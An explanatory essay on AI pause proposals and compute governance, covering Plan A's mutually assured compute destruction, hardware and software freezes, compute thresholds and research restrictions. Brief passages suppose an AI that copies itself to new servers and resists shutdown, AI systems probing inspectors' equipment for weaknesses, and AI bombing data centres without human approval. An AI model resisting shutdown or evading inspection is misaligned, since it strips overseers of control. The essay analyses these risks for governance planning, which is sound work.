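One of the plan's writers acknowledges that extra chips could easily make a failed deal riskier than no slowdown at all. Another estimates a 50 per cent chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously weaken within ten years.

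### Mutually assured compute destruction

*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) summarises an interview in which Daniel Kokotajlo lists making progress reversible as one of the plan's four principles. The plan aims to keep new chips from outlasting the deal between the United States and China. The United States would put nearly all its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China's forces, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working unless they regularly received encrypted messages from the other country.

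If China caught the United States breaking the deal, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the American data centres. The United States could do the same to China. The proposal calls this mutually assured compute destruction. It is also meant to avoid fighting over the sites. Because the United States couldn't defend a data centre in Mongolia, it would probably wreck the chips as it left, so that China couldn't use them. Each country would keep a smaller reserve of chips in "cold storage", in proportion to its share before the deal.

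Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) treats this as a version of an older idea, in which countries deter each other from trying to dominate AI by threatening to sabotage the attempt. Plan A also deliberately puts the chips where a rival can reach them.

Forethought doubts that either government would detect cheating fast enough. If inspectors took several days, the explosion might already be over. The cheating country might also have copied its models and methods to a safe place, which would give it a head start in rebuilding. It could use millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses in the inspectors' equipment. Forethought therefore wants AI systems everywhere to have safeguards against doing this work.

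Destroying the chips quickly could be just as hard. A country planning to cheat could secretly disable the shutdown mechanism and prepare to fly in troops to defend its data centres. Forethought suggests keeping each country's forces well away from its own sites. This would be harder with more than two powerful countries. If Europe caught up and split its data centres between places the United States could reach and places China could reach, the United States would have to rely on China to destroy some of them, and China and Europe could cheat together.

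Forethought worries most that a government able to destroy the chips would decide against it. The threat of nuclear retaliation can work without anyone launching a missile, but if the United States cheated, China would have to give up its own data centres to destroy America's. China would also lose ground, because the chips in cold storage reflect the old balance of power. Forethought says that by 2040 the United States would have about 35 per cent of the world's compute and China 20 per cent, while their shares of the compute in cold storage would be 80 and 8 per cent. Destroying the data centres would therefore take China from roughly half of America's compute to a tenth of it.

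The destruction would also have to extend well beyond data centres. A country with working chip factories could soon replace its chips, and one with enough robots could soon replace its factories, so the other side would have to destroy the factories and robots too. By then, that might mean destroying most of the physical economy. Companies would fight this hard, and Forethought notes that Nvidia has already persuaded the US government to relax export controls that were far less costly. A new president might also be less afraid of AI than the one who signed the deal.

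Forethought suggests, as one possible fix, that very reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy. People would also have to trust AI with the kind of decision the deal is meant to postpone.

Other critics doubt that the arrangement would get as far as a crisis. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (2026) argues that vulnerable data centres won't necessarily make the deal stable, and that Canada and Mongolia have their own interests. Mowshowitz quotes one reaction that Canadian voters would never accept thousands of Chinese data centres, but he thinks they might if Canada made enough money from them.

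Even if the destruction succeeded, the published methods and the chips in cold storage would remain. If the requirement were 10^24 FLOP, a reserve of 100,000 H100s could meet it in seven hours, so destroying everything else would do little to stop a race to superintelligence. Destruction would help much more if the requirement were 10^30 FLOP, which would take the same reserve about 800 years.

### Freezing hardware and advancing through software

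Forethought leans towards the opposite plan, in which governments would ban new chip factories and stop adding to the stock of compute, then let AI advance slowly through better software. If the deal broke down, there would be no huge stock of new chips, so any intelligence explosion would be slower and governments would have less reason to strike first.

Forethought concedes that progress through hardware is probably safer, because developers can use very large models whose reasoning people can read. With limited hardware, they might have to use smaller models and neuralese, which people can't read. But Forethought argues that somebody will have to learn how to make neuralese safe eventually, and could do so with help from the safer models.

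The other drawback is that new software is likely to leak to secret projects, while chips are much harder to steal. Forethought proposes better security and favouring methods that work only at very large scale. Developers could also design software to run well only on their own specialised chips. Favouring large-scale methods could be fairly effective if Gundlach and colleagues are right that much of past progress helped mainly large runs. But somebody would have to judge, before a method leaked, whether anyone could adapt it to a small cluster.

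A reader of Forethought thought software was clearly the worse route. Software progress is hard to predict, and someone might find a method that learns from much less data. Governments would also have to agree on which research to allow, whereas they can count chips. The reader considered it fortunate that current AI needs so much compute, and didn't want to encourage research that could change this.

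The AI Futures Project has considered going further and dismantling the chip supply chain altogether. One of Plan A's authors said this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about hidden chips. A covert project with 100,000 GPUs would have little advantage in a world with many legal data centres, but without them it might be ahead of everyone, and after ten years of work on methods it might be close to superintelligence.

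As the number of legal chips grows, hidden ones matter less but become harder to rule out. If the world's stock grew a hundredfold from 200 million H100e, inspectors would have to account for all but 0.0025 per cent of it to show that nobody was hiding 500,000.

Forethought's final argument for starting with software is that it keeps more options open. Governments could build more hardware later if they needed it, though this would take time. If they started with hardware and found that they couldn't reliably destroy it, they would have to persuade owners to give up enormously valuable data centres and factories.

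That argument is strong if dangerous AI needs a great many chips. It is weaker if the requirement is already low or could fall quickly, because software progress would lower it further. Governments could dismantle data centres, at great expense, but they couldn't reverse progress in software.

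## How the case for a pause changes with the compute required

A halt on large training runs stops working once people outside its limits have enough hardware to train a dangerous system. Better methods make this happen sooner by lowering the compute required, as does any growth in unmonitored hardware.

### How much time a halt buys

Suppose that training a catastrophically dangerous system takes R FLOP today, and that someone outside the limits can gather enough hardware to do U FLOP in one run. During the halt, the requirement falls by a factor of a each year and the outsider's hardware grows by a factor of h. After t years the requirement is R ÷ a^t, and the outsider can do U × h^t. The two are equal when t reaches

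T = ln(R ÷ U) ÷ ln(a × h)

This formula is only an illustration and doesn't come from any of the proposals. It treats both rates as constant. It also assumes that the outsider knows the best methods anyone has found, so T is too short if researchers keep those methods secret. But it leaves out sudden breakthroughs and stolen models, either of which could make the halt useless at once.

Suppose dangerous AI would require 10^28 FLOP, twenty times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Suppose also that the outsider can do 10^24 FLOP, about what 80 H100s do in a year at 40 per cent of top speed.

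| How fast the requirement falls | T if unmonitored hardware doesn't grow | T if it grows 1.4× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 60× a year | 2.2 years | 2.1 years |
| 3× a year | 8.4 years | 6.4 years |
| 3× a year, slowed to a quarter of its speed | 33.5 years | 15.1 years |

In the last row, a year under the halt brings as much progress as three months did before, so the requirement falls only 1.3× a year. Slowing progress that much would probably take more than a freeze on hardware. In the AI Futures Project's simplified calculation, a freeze slowed the search for better methods to about half speed, which would give 17 years.

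The last column assumes that outsiders' hardware improves as fast as chip performance per dollar has been improving. That improvement hardly matters if methods improve 60× a year, but it cuts the 33.5 years by more than half. Governments that slow research therefore have more to gain from controlling chip sales.

The answer also depends on how much hardware the outsider has. Suppose the compute requirement falls by a factor of three each year and the outsider's hardware stays the same. Someone running a single RTX 4090 all year round would need almost 15 years to reach the capability that now requires 10^28 FLOP, while the 500,000 H100s in Plan A's covert project would get there in less than six months. Nobody knows the requirement to within a factor of a thousand, which is equivalent to more than six years of decline at the same rate.

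If the requirement is 6×10^22 FLOP, the computation a brain does in twenty years at the speed Byrnes estimates, the outsider's 80 H100s could meet it in about three weeks. The gap has then already closed, and the only remaining protection is that people don't know the method. The formula can't predict how long that will last, because *a* describes how existing methods improve.

### If danger needs more compute than any present cluster

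If dangerous AI required 10^30 FLOP, a developer with a million H100s would need 79 years for a single training run, so a pause would be easy to enforce and not very urgent. These conditions best suit the "pause button" proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues, which would prevent dangerous training by restricting access to compute.

Governments could limit only the largest projects. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay that proposes such limits, works through an example with caps of 10^27 FLOP for training a model and 10^20 FLOP/s for running one, which is the full speed of 100,000 H100 chips. The essay compares large amounts of compute to enriched uranium, which is scarce, expensive and hard to produce.

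Its counting rules address some obvious ways around a cap. A fine-tuned model's total includes the original model's training, and a distilled model's total includes the training of the larger model it was distilled from. But an inspector who finds only the smaller training run may not know about the larger one. Discarded trial models don't count, so a developer could also use far more compute than the cap while searching for a good model.

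If dangerous AI would need far more compute than today's models, the main drawback of pausing now would be losing models that were still safe. Belrose argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that a pause would force alignment researchers, who study how to make AI do what people intend, to test their ideas only on models like GPT-4 or weaker. That objection is strongest in this case, because researchers could safely study models well beyond today's. A compute limit far above the present frontier would avoid most of the problem. A long pause at the present frontier would also let chips accumulate, which does the most harm when the dangerous training run is just out of reach.

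### If about 10^24 FLOP is enough

Dozens of existing models took more than 10^24 FLOP to train, and none has caused a catastrophe. If 10^24 FLOP is enough to train a dangerous AI, doing so probably requires better methods or data than the developers of those models had. Any large AI company could then build the system within days of finding the right method, since 10,000 H100s can do 10^24 FLOP in three days.

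A pause could still work, but it would have to start soon and cover much smaller clusters. Sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI's treaty would let anyone keep unregistered, can do about 2×10^23 FLOP in a year. The compute needed for dangerous AI would drop to that level in 18 months if it fell 3× a year, and in five months if it fell 60× a year. If restrictions on research made the 3× decline four times slower, it would take almost six years, so those restrictions matter more here than the exact limit on hardware.

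Groups with small legal clusters might also combine them over the internet. Barnett suggests several responses:

- Governments could cap the memory of unmonitored clusters, which might be enough to prevent this.
- They could lower the permitted cluster size, but inspectors would then have to track many more owners.
- Internet providers could look for the data traffic that a shared training run produces, though a competent group might disguise it.
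- Intelligence agencies could look for the groups directly.

If governments don't trust the monitoring, Barnett's last resort is to switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors check that the chips have no power. People would also lose the use of existing AI, which would make the halt much more expensive.

A participant in the discussion of Senator Sanders's data-centre bill suggested a milder rule, under which AI chips that cost more than $1,000 would run only code with an approved digital signature. The participant thought hardly anyone would notice, since phones and games consoles already work this way. Nick Tarleton objected that the rule would limit far more people than nuclear inspections do. He added that no law requires phones to have these restrictions, and that anyone who dislikes them can buy an unrestricted computer. He accepted that little would change in practice if ordinary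 processors stayed unrestricted. But that exemption is safe only while ordinary processors are too slow to train dangerous AI.

Enforcement between countries would be harder too. In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher discusses sanctioning governments that break a treaty and, if necessary, destroying their infrastructure. A giant data centre is an obvious target, but eighty H100s fit in ten servers, which could be in almost any building.

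### If it needs little compute but nobody knows the method

Byrnes thinks dangerous AI will probably arrive this way, and he doubts that governments can stop it. In *Foom & Doom 1* he estimates that once researchers have found and developed the method, tens of thousands of people or groups around the world will be able to train a superintelligence from scratch. He thinks that knowing where every giant data centre is and what code it runs would help governments only marginally.

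Byrnes is no more hopeful about the period before the discovery. He thinks the discovery depends on researchers who experiment with small models and publish what they find, and he considers it a waste of time even to discuss regulating them. Campaigns against AI concentrate on language models, which lets people working on alternatives present themselves as allies. Many of these people, he says, already describe their work as making AI more "controllable" or "robust". A long-time volunteer for the campaign group PauseAI replied that the group opposes more capable AI however people build it.

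Byrnes's pessimism is more convincing about the world after the discovery, when inspectors would have to watch tens of thousands of possible developers, than before it, when governments would only have to slow down a research field. A participant in the discussion of the Sanders bill was about 85 per cent confident that cutting off industrial-scale investment would be enough, because independent researchers wouldn't get there any time soon. There is also some hope for governments if Greenblatt is right that the first version would be inefficient, since people would then need large clusters to run it.

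#### Restricting research

If governments can't control the hardware, they could try to control the research, as MIRI's treaty would. Barnett wants such restrictions to cover only work that makes AI more capable in general. He thinks they could fail because researchers might move to countries that refuse to cooperate. He also thinks they could fail because a government with no secret AI research can't prove it without letting inspectors into its classified research programmes.

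Nuclear weapons offer a partial precedent. The participant who wanted to cut off investment argued that governments have greatly restricted research into cheaper ways of making them. Another participant answered that the restrictions start very late. Physicists have explored using lasers to enrich uranium since the 1970s, and they can freely publish basic research that might one day make enrichment cheap. The authorities step in only when someone tries to build an actual enrichment system. No very cheap method has appeared so far, but the rules may have contributed little to that.

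Late intervention would be especially risky if Byrnes is right that at most 30 person-years of work will separate the first impressive results from superintelligence. A third participant thought that rules of this kind would barely slow the important research but would remove the visible products and demonstrations that warn people how close superintelligence is.

Earlier intervention would do more damage to open science. Tarleton thinks it is feasible to discover a much more efficient kind of AI through theoretical work alone. To prevent that, officials would have to police papers and conversations and decide which ideas were dangerous before anyone had tested them. In the 2023 online debate about a pause, one contributor argued that stopping progress on methods would require worldwide monitoring and a police force to suppress what people ordinarily regard as free speech.

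Gyges, in *Against Doom & Pause AI*, thinks a long ban is unjustified in the first place. He regards AI as roughly a normal science, perhaps more dangerous than physics or biology but in the same way, and wants society to manage its risks as it does those of other sciences. Biologists have accepted limits on particular experiments, so his comparison is compatible with narrow restrictions, but it counts against closing a whole field just because one unknown idea in it might be dangerous.

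#### Delaying the discovery

A halt could be worth having even if it is bound to fail eventually. Byrnes himself would rather AGI came later, because researchers are far from ready to make it safe. One participant in the discussion of the Sanders bill compared the delay to remission from terminal cancer, which is valuable even without a cure.

Restrictions that make the discovery less likely could delay it by many years. Nobody knows the real chance of someone finding the method, but if it were 5 per cent a year, for example, the discovery would be more likely than not within 14 years. Restrictions that halved the yearly chance would extend that to 28 years.

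But a pause on large training runs might not make discovery any less likely. A commenter on Byrnes's post quoted François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles, as saying that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by perhaps five to ten years. Chollet blamed the end of open publication at the leading companies and the excitement about language models, which drew attention away from other research. If he is right, a pause on language models could send talented people back to searching for alternatives. Belrose's warning that a pause would push research underground, and into countries with looser rules, also applies more strongly to research on small computers, which is easy to hide.

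#### Preparing defences

Byrnes's own answer is to prepare for the discovery by working out how to control and test brain-like AI while it still looks unimportant. He thinks researchers can start by studying the brain. Paul Christiano has suggested using safe AI systems to take up the opportunities that a dangerous one would exploit. For example, they might secure computers that it could otherwise break into, or use spare chips before it can rent them. Another proposal is that large, closely monitored AI systems in secure data centres could police smaller ones elsewhere.

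These defences may not be ready in time. Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in two years at most, and possibly within a single training run. He also doubts that language models will ever be good enough to do the safety research for us. He expects progress to become even faster if news of the method spreads, though the public can't prepare if its discoverers keep it secret.

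This plan also conflicts with a halt. If only a superintelligence can defend against another one, somebody has to build the defender, which a halt would forbid. A halt would still allow ordinary precautions such as better computer security, but nobody knows how much protection they would give.

### If the system exists and runs on common hardware

Once a dangerous model exists, a ban on training can't stop people from running it. Barnett concludes that governments have to act before anyone trains one, because nobody could prove afterwards that it was gone.

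If an American company trained such a model, became alarmed and deleted every copy, China would want proof that no copies remained. Even tamper-proof records of the training wouldn't provide it, because someone could have recovered the weights through a side-channel attack, which involves working out what a chip is processing from physical traces such as its power use. The company's own staff could do this much more easily than a spy could.

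China would therefore want to keep monitoring the company's computers for signs that the model was running. But monitoring wouldn't reveal a copy that somebody had taken before it began. As long as China suspected that a copy survived, it would have a reason to train a similar model itself.

The model becomes harder to contain as it spreads. If a company had shared the weights with a few partners, the authorities might be able to prevent further copying, though they could hardly confirm that they had. If thousands of people had downloaded the weights, there would be no practical way to stop them all from running the model on small clusters, or on gaming PCs if Byrnes's estimate in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* is right.

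A model that could copy itself to new servers and resist attempts to shut it down would be even harder to stop. Barnett cites a report in which RAND, an American research institute, considers setting off electromagnetic pulses high in the atmosphere to disable electronics on the ground, or shutting down the global internet. Even those measures might fail, because some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

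A halt could still do some good at this stage. Inspectors could stop companies from openly training larger successors and keep anyone from running huge numbers of copies of the model in known data centres. But if the model could do AI research, it would keep lowering the compute requirement wherever people managed to run it.

#### Points of no return

Barnett lists fifteen developments that could cost governments the option of restraining AI. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse:

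- continued progress in methods
- new kinds of AI that need much less compute
- the training of a dangerous model
- its release
- the release of models that can operate without people

All of these involve knowledge or software, which people can copy. Barnett thinks governments could recover from most of the others, though often with difficulty. For example, they could find hidden chips if enough of them wanted to, and a country that had refused inspections could later allow them.

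Barnett recommends acting early because nobody can predict these points of no return, and governments may recognize them only after passing them. Governments don't know how many untracked chips are too many, and they can't tell what a model will be able to do before somebody trains it.

This advice never identifies a moment when waiting is safe. People could have used the same reasoning to demand a halt in 2020, which would have delayed many useful models that turned out not to be catastrophic. Barnett partly avoids the problem by asking for much less than a halt. He wants governments to track chips, have small users rent computing power instead of buying it, keep chipmaking in a few places, and require companies to report what their models can do. These steps would make a later halt possible while imposing a fairly small burden. They would help much less against a university group with a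 method that needs only a few chips.

### When a pause should start and end

A conditional pause starts only when tests show that models have reached some level of danger, whereas a temporary or indefinite pause could start now. Each works best under different assumptions about how much compute dangerous AI would need.

| Compute required | Conditional pause | Temporary pause | Indefinite pause |
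|---|---|---|---|
| More than any present cluster | Works well if capabilities rise gradually | Not needed yet, and chips may accumulate | Enforceable, but gives up years of safe progress |
| About 10^24 FLOP | Works only with a very cautious trigger | Leaves the problem harder unless research also stops | Needs research restrictions or ever lower limits |
| Little, with the method unknown | May never start in time | May not slow the search for the method | Depends almost entirely on restricting research |
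| Little, with a dangerous model in circulation | Too late for that model | Too late for that model | Can only prevent or delay successors |

A contributor to the 2023 debate preferred a conditional pause, which could begin when a model can do 80 per cent of the steps needed to copy itself to new machines, with 80 per cent reliability. Safety researchers would have better models to study by then. Clear evidence of danger would also make people more willing to stop, and to stop for longer. Companies would find the rule easier to accept because they wouldn't have to give up anything they were already doing.

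This approach tests a model after training, when Barnett thinks it may be too late. The two views are compatible if capabilities improve in small steps, because the trigger can be well below the level of real danger, but not if Byrnes is right that one training run could take a new kind of AI from unimpressive to superintelligent. He also expects such an AI to keep learning after training, so it might fail a test for a dangerous skill and learn that skill a month later.

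A temporary pause avoids relying on tests, but it can leave governments in a weaker position. If research keeps cutting the compute needed by a factor of three each year during a two-year pause on large runs, inspectors will have to find clusters a ninth as large by the end as at the start. The pause is useful mainly if governments use the time to register chips and agree on inspections.

Temporary pauses can also become permanent. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power that became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant. Another contributor to the 2023 debate thought AI could follow the same course, because nobody knows how to prove that a model is safe. He put the chance of open-ended restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years at between 10 and 50 per cent. He feared that enforcing them would eventually require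 a global police state, as training became cheap enough for almost anyone to do.

The contributor who preferred a conditional pause replied that governments could ban further progress in chips and methods instead, which seemed much easier than policing the whole world. In the formula, a and h would both be 1, and T would have no limit. That would work if governments could stop all progress, including secret progress. If methods still improved by 10 per cent a year, a gap from 10^24 to 10^28 FLOP would take 97 years to close, but a gap from 2×10^23 to 10^24 would take 17.

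Governments would also need to prepare for a conditional pause before it is triggered. Another participant in the 2023 debate pointed out that arms control treaties take years to negotiate and climate treaties often take a decade or more. If governments began negotiating only when a test showed danger, and took three years to agree, the computing power needed for dangerous AI would fall 27-fold before the pause began if it fell 3× a year, and 8,000-fold at Scher's best guess of 20× a year.

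## Whether cheap-hardware scenarios get too little attention

Some people think the debate about halting AI concentrates on giant data centres and mostly ignores the chance that dangerous AI will need very little hardware. One of them, the person who wanted security clearances for AI researchers, commented on the announcement of *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's scenario that sets out Plan A. The comment asked people to "please stop writing as if" limits on giant data centres were enough to prevent human extinction. The commenter later admitted to having only skimmed the plan.

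Byrnes, whom the commenter quoted, makes a similar complaint about the whole field. In *Foom & Doom 1* he guesses that more than 95 per cent of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. He says these people readily agree, if asked directly, that AI methods could change in important ways before then, but answer every other question as if they won't. He also reports that most researchers place his own scenario somewhere between "extraordinarily unlikely" and "already falsified".

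A reader of that post wrote that everyone was pointing so intensely at the dangers of language models that "I forgot to think about the case of non-LLM AGI". The reader had also found language models somewhat reassuring, because they seemed easier to align than the AI in MIRI's older scenarios and because the effort to make them bigger would probably slow down eventually, which would leave more time. Neither reason applies to a different kind of AI that runs on a few chips.

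Another reader was surprised that anyone found Byrnes's argument new, since people at MIRI had been making similar points for ages. The first reader agreed that much of it was old, but thought even MIRI had recently seemed to expect superintelligence to come from scaling up language models. So specialists had known about the possibility for years, but some stopped thinking about it when language models did so well.

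### What "too little" would mean

An unlikely scenario should get less attention than a likely one, so most people may be right to work on language models. The right amount of attention depends on how probable the scenario is and how much extra work on it could help.

If every doubling of the work on a scenario brings the same additional benefit, the best division of effort gives each scenario a share proportional to its probability times the usefulness of working on it. The table compares work on a low compute requirement with work on a high one.

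| Probability of a low requirement | Best share of effort if work on it is a quarter as useful | If equally useful | If four times as useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 5% | 17% |
| 20% | 6% | 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 20% | 50% | 80% |

If Byrnes is right about the 95 per cent, scenarios in which dangerous AI needs little computing power probably get no more than about 5 per cent of the field's effort. That share is about right for someone who gives them a 20 per cent chance and thinks little would help, but far too small for someone who puts the chance at 50 per cent.

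One participant in these debates thought it important that somebody consider what happens if AGI comes from something other than language models. But that person would become more pessimistic if most researchers in agent foundations, the theoretical study of how rational agents think and choose, discounted language models and worked on something else.

### What the plans propose

Detailed plans are a better test of the complaint than open letters like the one of March 2023, which are too short to go into enforcement. An early plan is the draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), which Miotti wrote while at the AI company Conjecture.

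| Plan | Compute that dangerous AI needs | Considers a low requirement? | What it proposes for one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's treaty, 2023 | No estimate, but a ban above 10^24 FLOP | Expects the requirement to fall over time | Yearly reviews of the limit, and a ban on human-level AI whatever its size |
| MIRI's agreement, 2025 | "Nobody knows", but a ban above 10^24 FLOP | Yes | A ban on research that would lower the requirement |
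| Barnett's *The Closing Window*, 2026 | No estimate | Yes, down to a single consumer graphics card | Restrictions on research, with the details left open |
| AI Futures Project's Plan A, 2026 | No fixed figure | Briefly, as a new method that secret projects could use | Slower research on methods, all of it public, with bans on methods that look unsafe |

All four plans allow for a fall in the computing power that dangerous AI would need, so their authors don't think limits on giant data centres are enough. Another participant in the Plan A discussion called the original complaint overstated and quoted passages in which the plan's authors try to slow work on better methods. Forethought describes Plan A as a pause on software progress from about 2030.

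The complaint is more convincing about what the plans would do if dangerous AI turned out to need little compute. Miotti's treaty would outlaw human-level AI no matter how little compute it took, but governments would have to report only "large concentrations" of advanced hardware. The treaty defines advanced hardware as chips that can build an AI system above 10^21 FLOP, the level at which regulation starts. An RTX 4090 gaming card at full speed could perform that many operations in under five months, so the definition, read literally, could cover gaming cards, though nobody would have to report owning one.

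Miotti's yearly reviews would also have to lower the limit quickly. MIRI chose the same figure of 10^24 FLOP two years after he did. If the compute requirement falls 3× a year, a 10^24 FLOP run in 2025 could produce a system that would have taken 9×10^24 FLOP in 2023. To keep out the same systems, the reviews would have had to lower his limit to about 10^23 FLOP by 2025.

Barnett introduces new kinds of AI with the words "more speculatively" and gives them one sentence before turning to the more familiar problem of people getting more from existing models by running them for longer. In his table of how fifteen threats to a future halt affect each other, only one other threat, the failure of restrictions on research, can lead to a new kind of AI. Preparing such restrictions seems the obvious precaution, but none of his five recommendations is about them, while three are about chips.

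Plan A considers home computers mainly as parts of a very large training run. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the Plan A team's estimate that training one frontier model this way would require linking about 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world. This is a good reason to leave home computers alone as long as dangerous AI needs a frontier-sized run, but it doesn't apply to a method that needs only one computer.

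For that case, Plan A relies on officials to spot dangerous research and agree to ban it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan describes in great detail how to make all use of compute visible to governments but contains no procedures for making decisions. If a method that needed only cheap hardware were close, those decisions would matter more than any of the plan's measures on chips.

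Plan A's authors knew that dangerous AI might run on cheap hardware. Tremlett (2026), in *AI 2040*, lists the plan's six named authors, including Ryan Greenblatt, who had written the most detailed reply to Byrnes a year earlier. He thought the first version of a new kind of AI would need a large cluster. Plan A is what one would expect from people who had heard the argument for cheap hardware and didn't find it very likely.

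Four plans are too few to represent the field, and two of them come from MIRI, where people have worried about superintelligence on cheap hardware for longer than almost anyone else.

### Present systems need large clusters

The simplest reason to focus on enormous data centres, as most discussion does, is that they produce the AI that people worry about today. Astral Codex Ten reports that the largest successful training run spread over separate sites has reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, and even that run used specialised AI chips. Linking hundreds of small chips to replace one H100 works badly, because they have too little memory and exchange data too slowly.

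Language models are also the main reason anyone expects superintelligence soon. One of Byrnes's commenters argued that if they turn out to be a dead end, we should feel relieved, because a replacement probably won't come soon. Someone in the same exchange worried that people expect AGI in a decade or so even if current progress fizzles out, and suspected that they had never re-examined that belief. If so, the possibility of a new method that needs little computing power may be getting too much attention rather than too little.

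This is a reasonable defence of a plan for the next few years, but not of a halt that might last decades, as MIRI's might, because a cheap-hardware scenario doesn't require a new kind of AI. If the compute requirement falls 3× a year, a model that would take as much compute to train today as Grok 4 did could be trained on a single gaming card about eleven years from now. The trend may well slow before then, but anyone designing a long halt has to say what would slow it.

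### Breakthroughs on small hardware are rare

A defender of Plan A's forecasts pointed out that people have been able to think about brain-like designs for quite a while without success, which suggests that finding one is hard. The defender would worry more if someone showed that Plan A would greatly increase the effort spent looking for such designs.

A halt might push researchers to look for a new paradigm. A reader of Astral Codex Ten expected that they wouldn't put their full effort into finding one until scaling stalled, and a legal limit on large training runs would stall it. Making models bigger worked very well over the past few years, so the record from that period may understate how much researchers would find if they couldn't scale. Plan A would weaken this effect because it lets legal developers keep adding chips.

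The method might also be further along than it looks. In another online exchange, one person thought it extremely unlikely that a new paradigm could go from conception to a working AGI within seven years. Another replied that someone may have conceived it ten or more years ago. Researchers have been working on many alternatives to language models for years or decades, and these are little known because they don't do anything impressive yet.

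The history of the transformer supports both sides. Its inventors needed only eight GPUs, so a small group can make a very important discovery. But most of the benefit appeared in much larger training runs. A commenter on Byrnes's post expects the same of any successor, because a better design may show no advantage until the network reaches a certain size. Transformers, for instance, don't beat older image-recognition networks until the task is hard enough. The commenter concludes that someone with a GPU or two won't do anything dangerous with a new paradigm. In support, they cite an estimate from OpenAI's o3 model that it would take 5,000 modern GPUs to match the traffic between the brain's neurons, though they hadn't checked it.

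### Planning for cases where enforcement can work

There is also an argument for concentrating on large clusters even if dangerous AI quite likely needs little computing power. The reader of MIRI's explanation who thought 10^20 FLOP might be enough argued that no plan should depend on enforcing such a low limit. A reader of Astral Codex Ten wrote that if anyone can ever train dangerous AI on a desktop computer, "we're done anyway".

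The logic is that a scenario where every plan fails gives you no reason to prefer one plan to another. If they all fail when dangerous AI needs only 10^20 FLOP, you may as well choose the plan that does best when it needs 10^26, even if you think 10^20 is more likely.

This argument works only if the choice of plan makes no difference in the hopeless case, and there are two reasons to doubt that. The first is that governments might still delay the discovery of a method that needs little computing power, even if they could do nothing once it was found. The comment about 10^20 FLOP also makes sense on this reading. If nobody could enforce such a limit, the plan has to keep the world from ever needing one, and that calls for more attention to research.

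The other is that a plan can make the hopeless case more likely, or worse when it comes. Plan A would publish new methods and greatly increase the number of chips. One participant in the discussion of the plan first dismissed the danger of a breakthrough on modest hardware, because a model would still need to be big enough however well it learned. The participant withdrew the comment after noticing that Plan A deliberately holds back methods while hardware keeps growing. A breakthrough that happened anyway would then have a much bigger effect than if governments had slowed the growth of hardware instead. Planners who ignore methods that need little computing power because they seem hopeless to address will leave this danger out when they compare plans.

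The person who complained about Plan A reasons in a similar way but reaches the opposite conclusion, because the two commenters disagree about what is hopeless. This commenter recommends "playing to our outs", an expression from card games. It means that a player who is losing badly should assume the few cards that could still save the game will turn up, and play accordingly. The commenter thinks a sudden surge of political will to slow AI down could still save the situation. People should therefore have a plan ready that would work if that happens, and the commenter doesn't think limits on data centres would.

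MIRI gave little weight to ease of enforcement. It acknowledged that high limits are easier to monitor, since 100,000 chips doing a run of 10^26 FLOP are much more noticeable than 1,000 chips doing 10^24. It chose the lower limit anyway, mainly because it worried that a limit set too high would let somebody build a superintelligence legally.

### Missing forecasts

We would need to know how likely low computing requirements are to judge whether they get too little attention. No survey or forecasting tournament since the start of 2025 seems to have covered this. The Metaculus forecast of 3×10^17 FLOP/s dates from early 2023, before most of the models discussed here existed, and it was about running an AGI, not training one.

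Several people have given probabilities for related questions:

- Byrnes's 75 per cent is the chance that one gaming PC could run a human-level AGI at human speed, once people have known the method for three years. It isn't the chance that anyone will find the method soon.
- A commenter on his 2025 post gave about a 20 per cent chance of AGI within ten years if progress in language models fizzles out. But the estimate is about when AGI will arrive, and it includes methods that need large clusters.
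- In the exchange about the seven-year forecast, the person replying took "extremely unlikely" to mean less than 0.1 per cent, and would have had no objection to "less than 20 per cent".
- One of Plan A's authors put the chance that a secret project would reach AI better than top human experts by 2040, without anyone detecting it, at around 10 per cent. That project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal, which is still an enormous amount.

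A more useful forecast would estimate the least compute anyone could use to train a catastrophically dangerous system by a given year, and the probability that this figure is below 10^24 or 10^22 FLOP. Forecasters would need to give separate estimates for a world with a halt and one without, because a halt could change how fast the requirement falls. They would also need to distinguish between training a model from scratch and modifying one that people can already download.

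The chance that dangerous AI would need little computing power could greatly affect how researchers should spend their time. If work on the low-requirement and high-requirement cases is equally useful, a 0.1 per cent chance of a low requirement would justify assigning one researcher in a thousand to that case, and a 20 per cent chance would justify assigning one in five.
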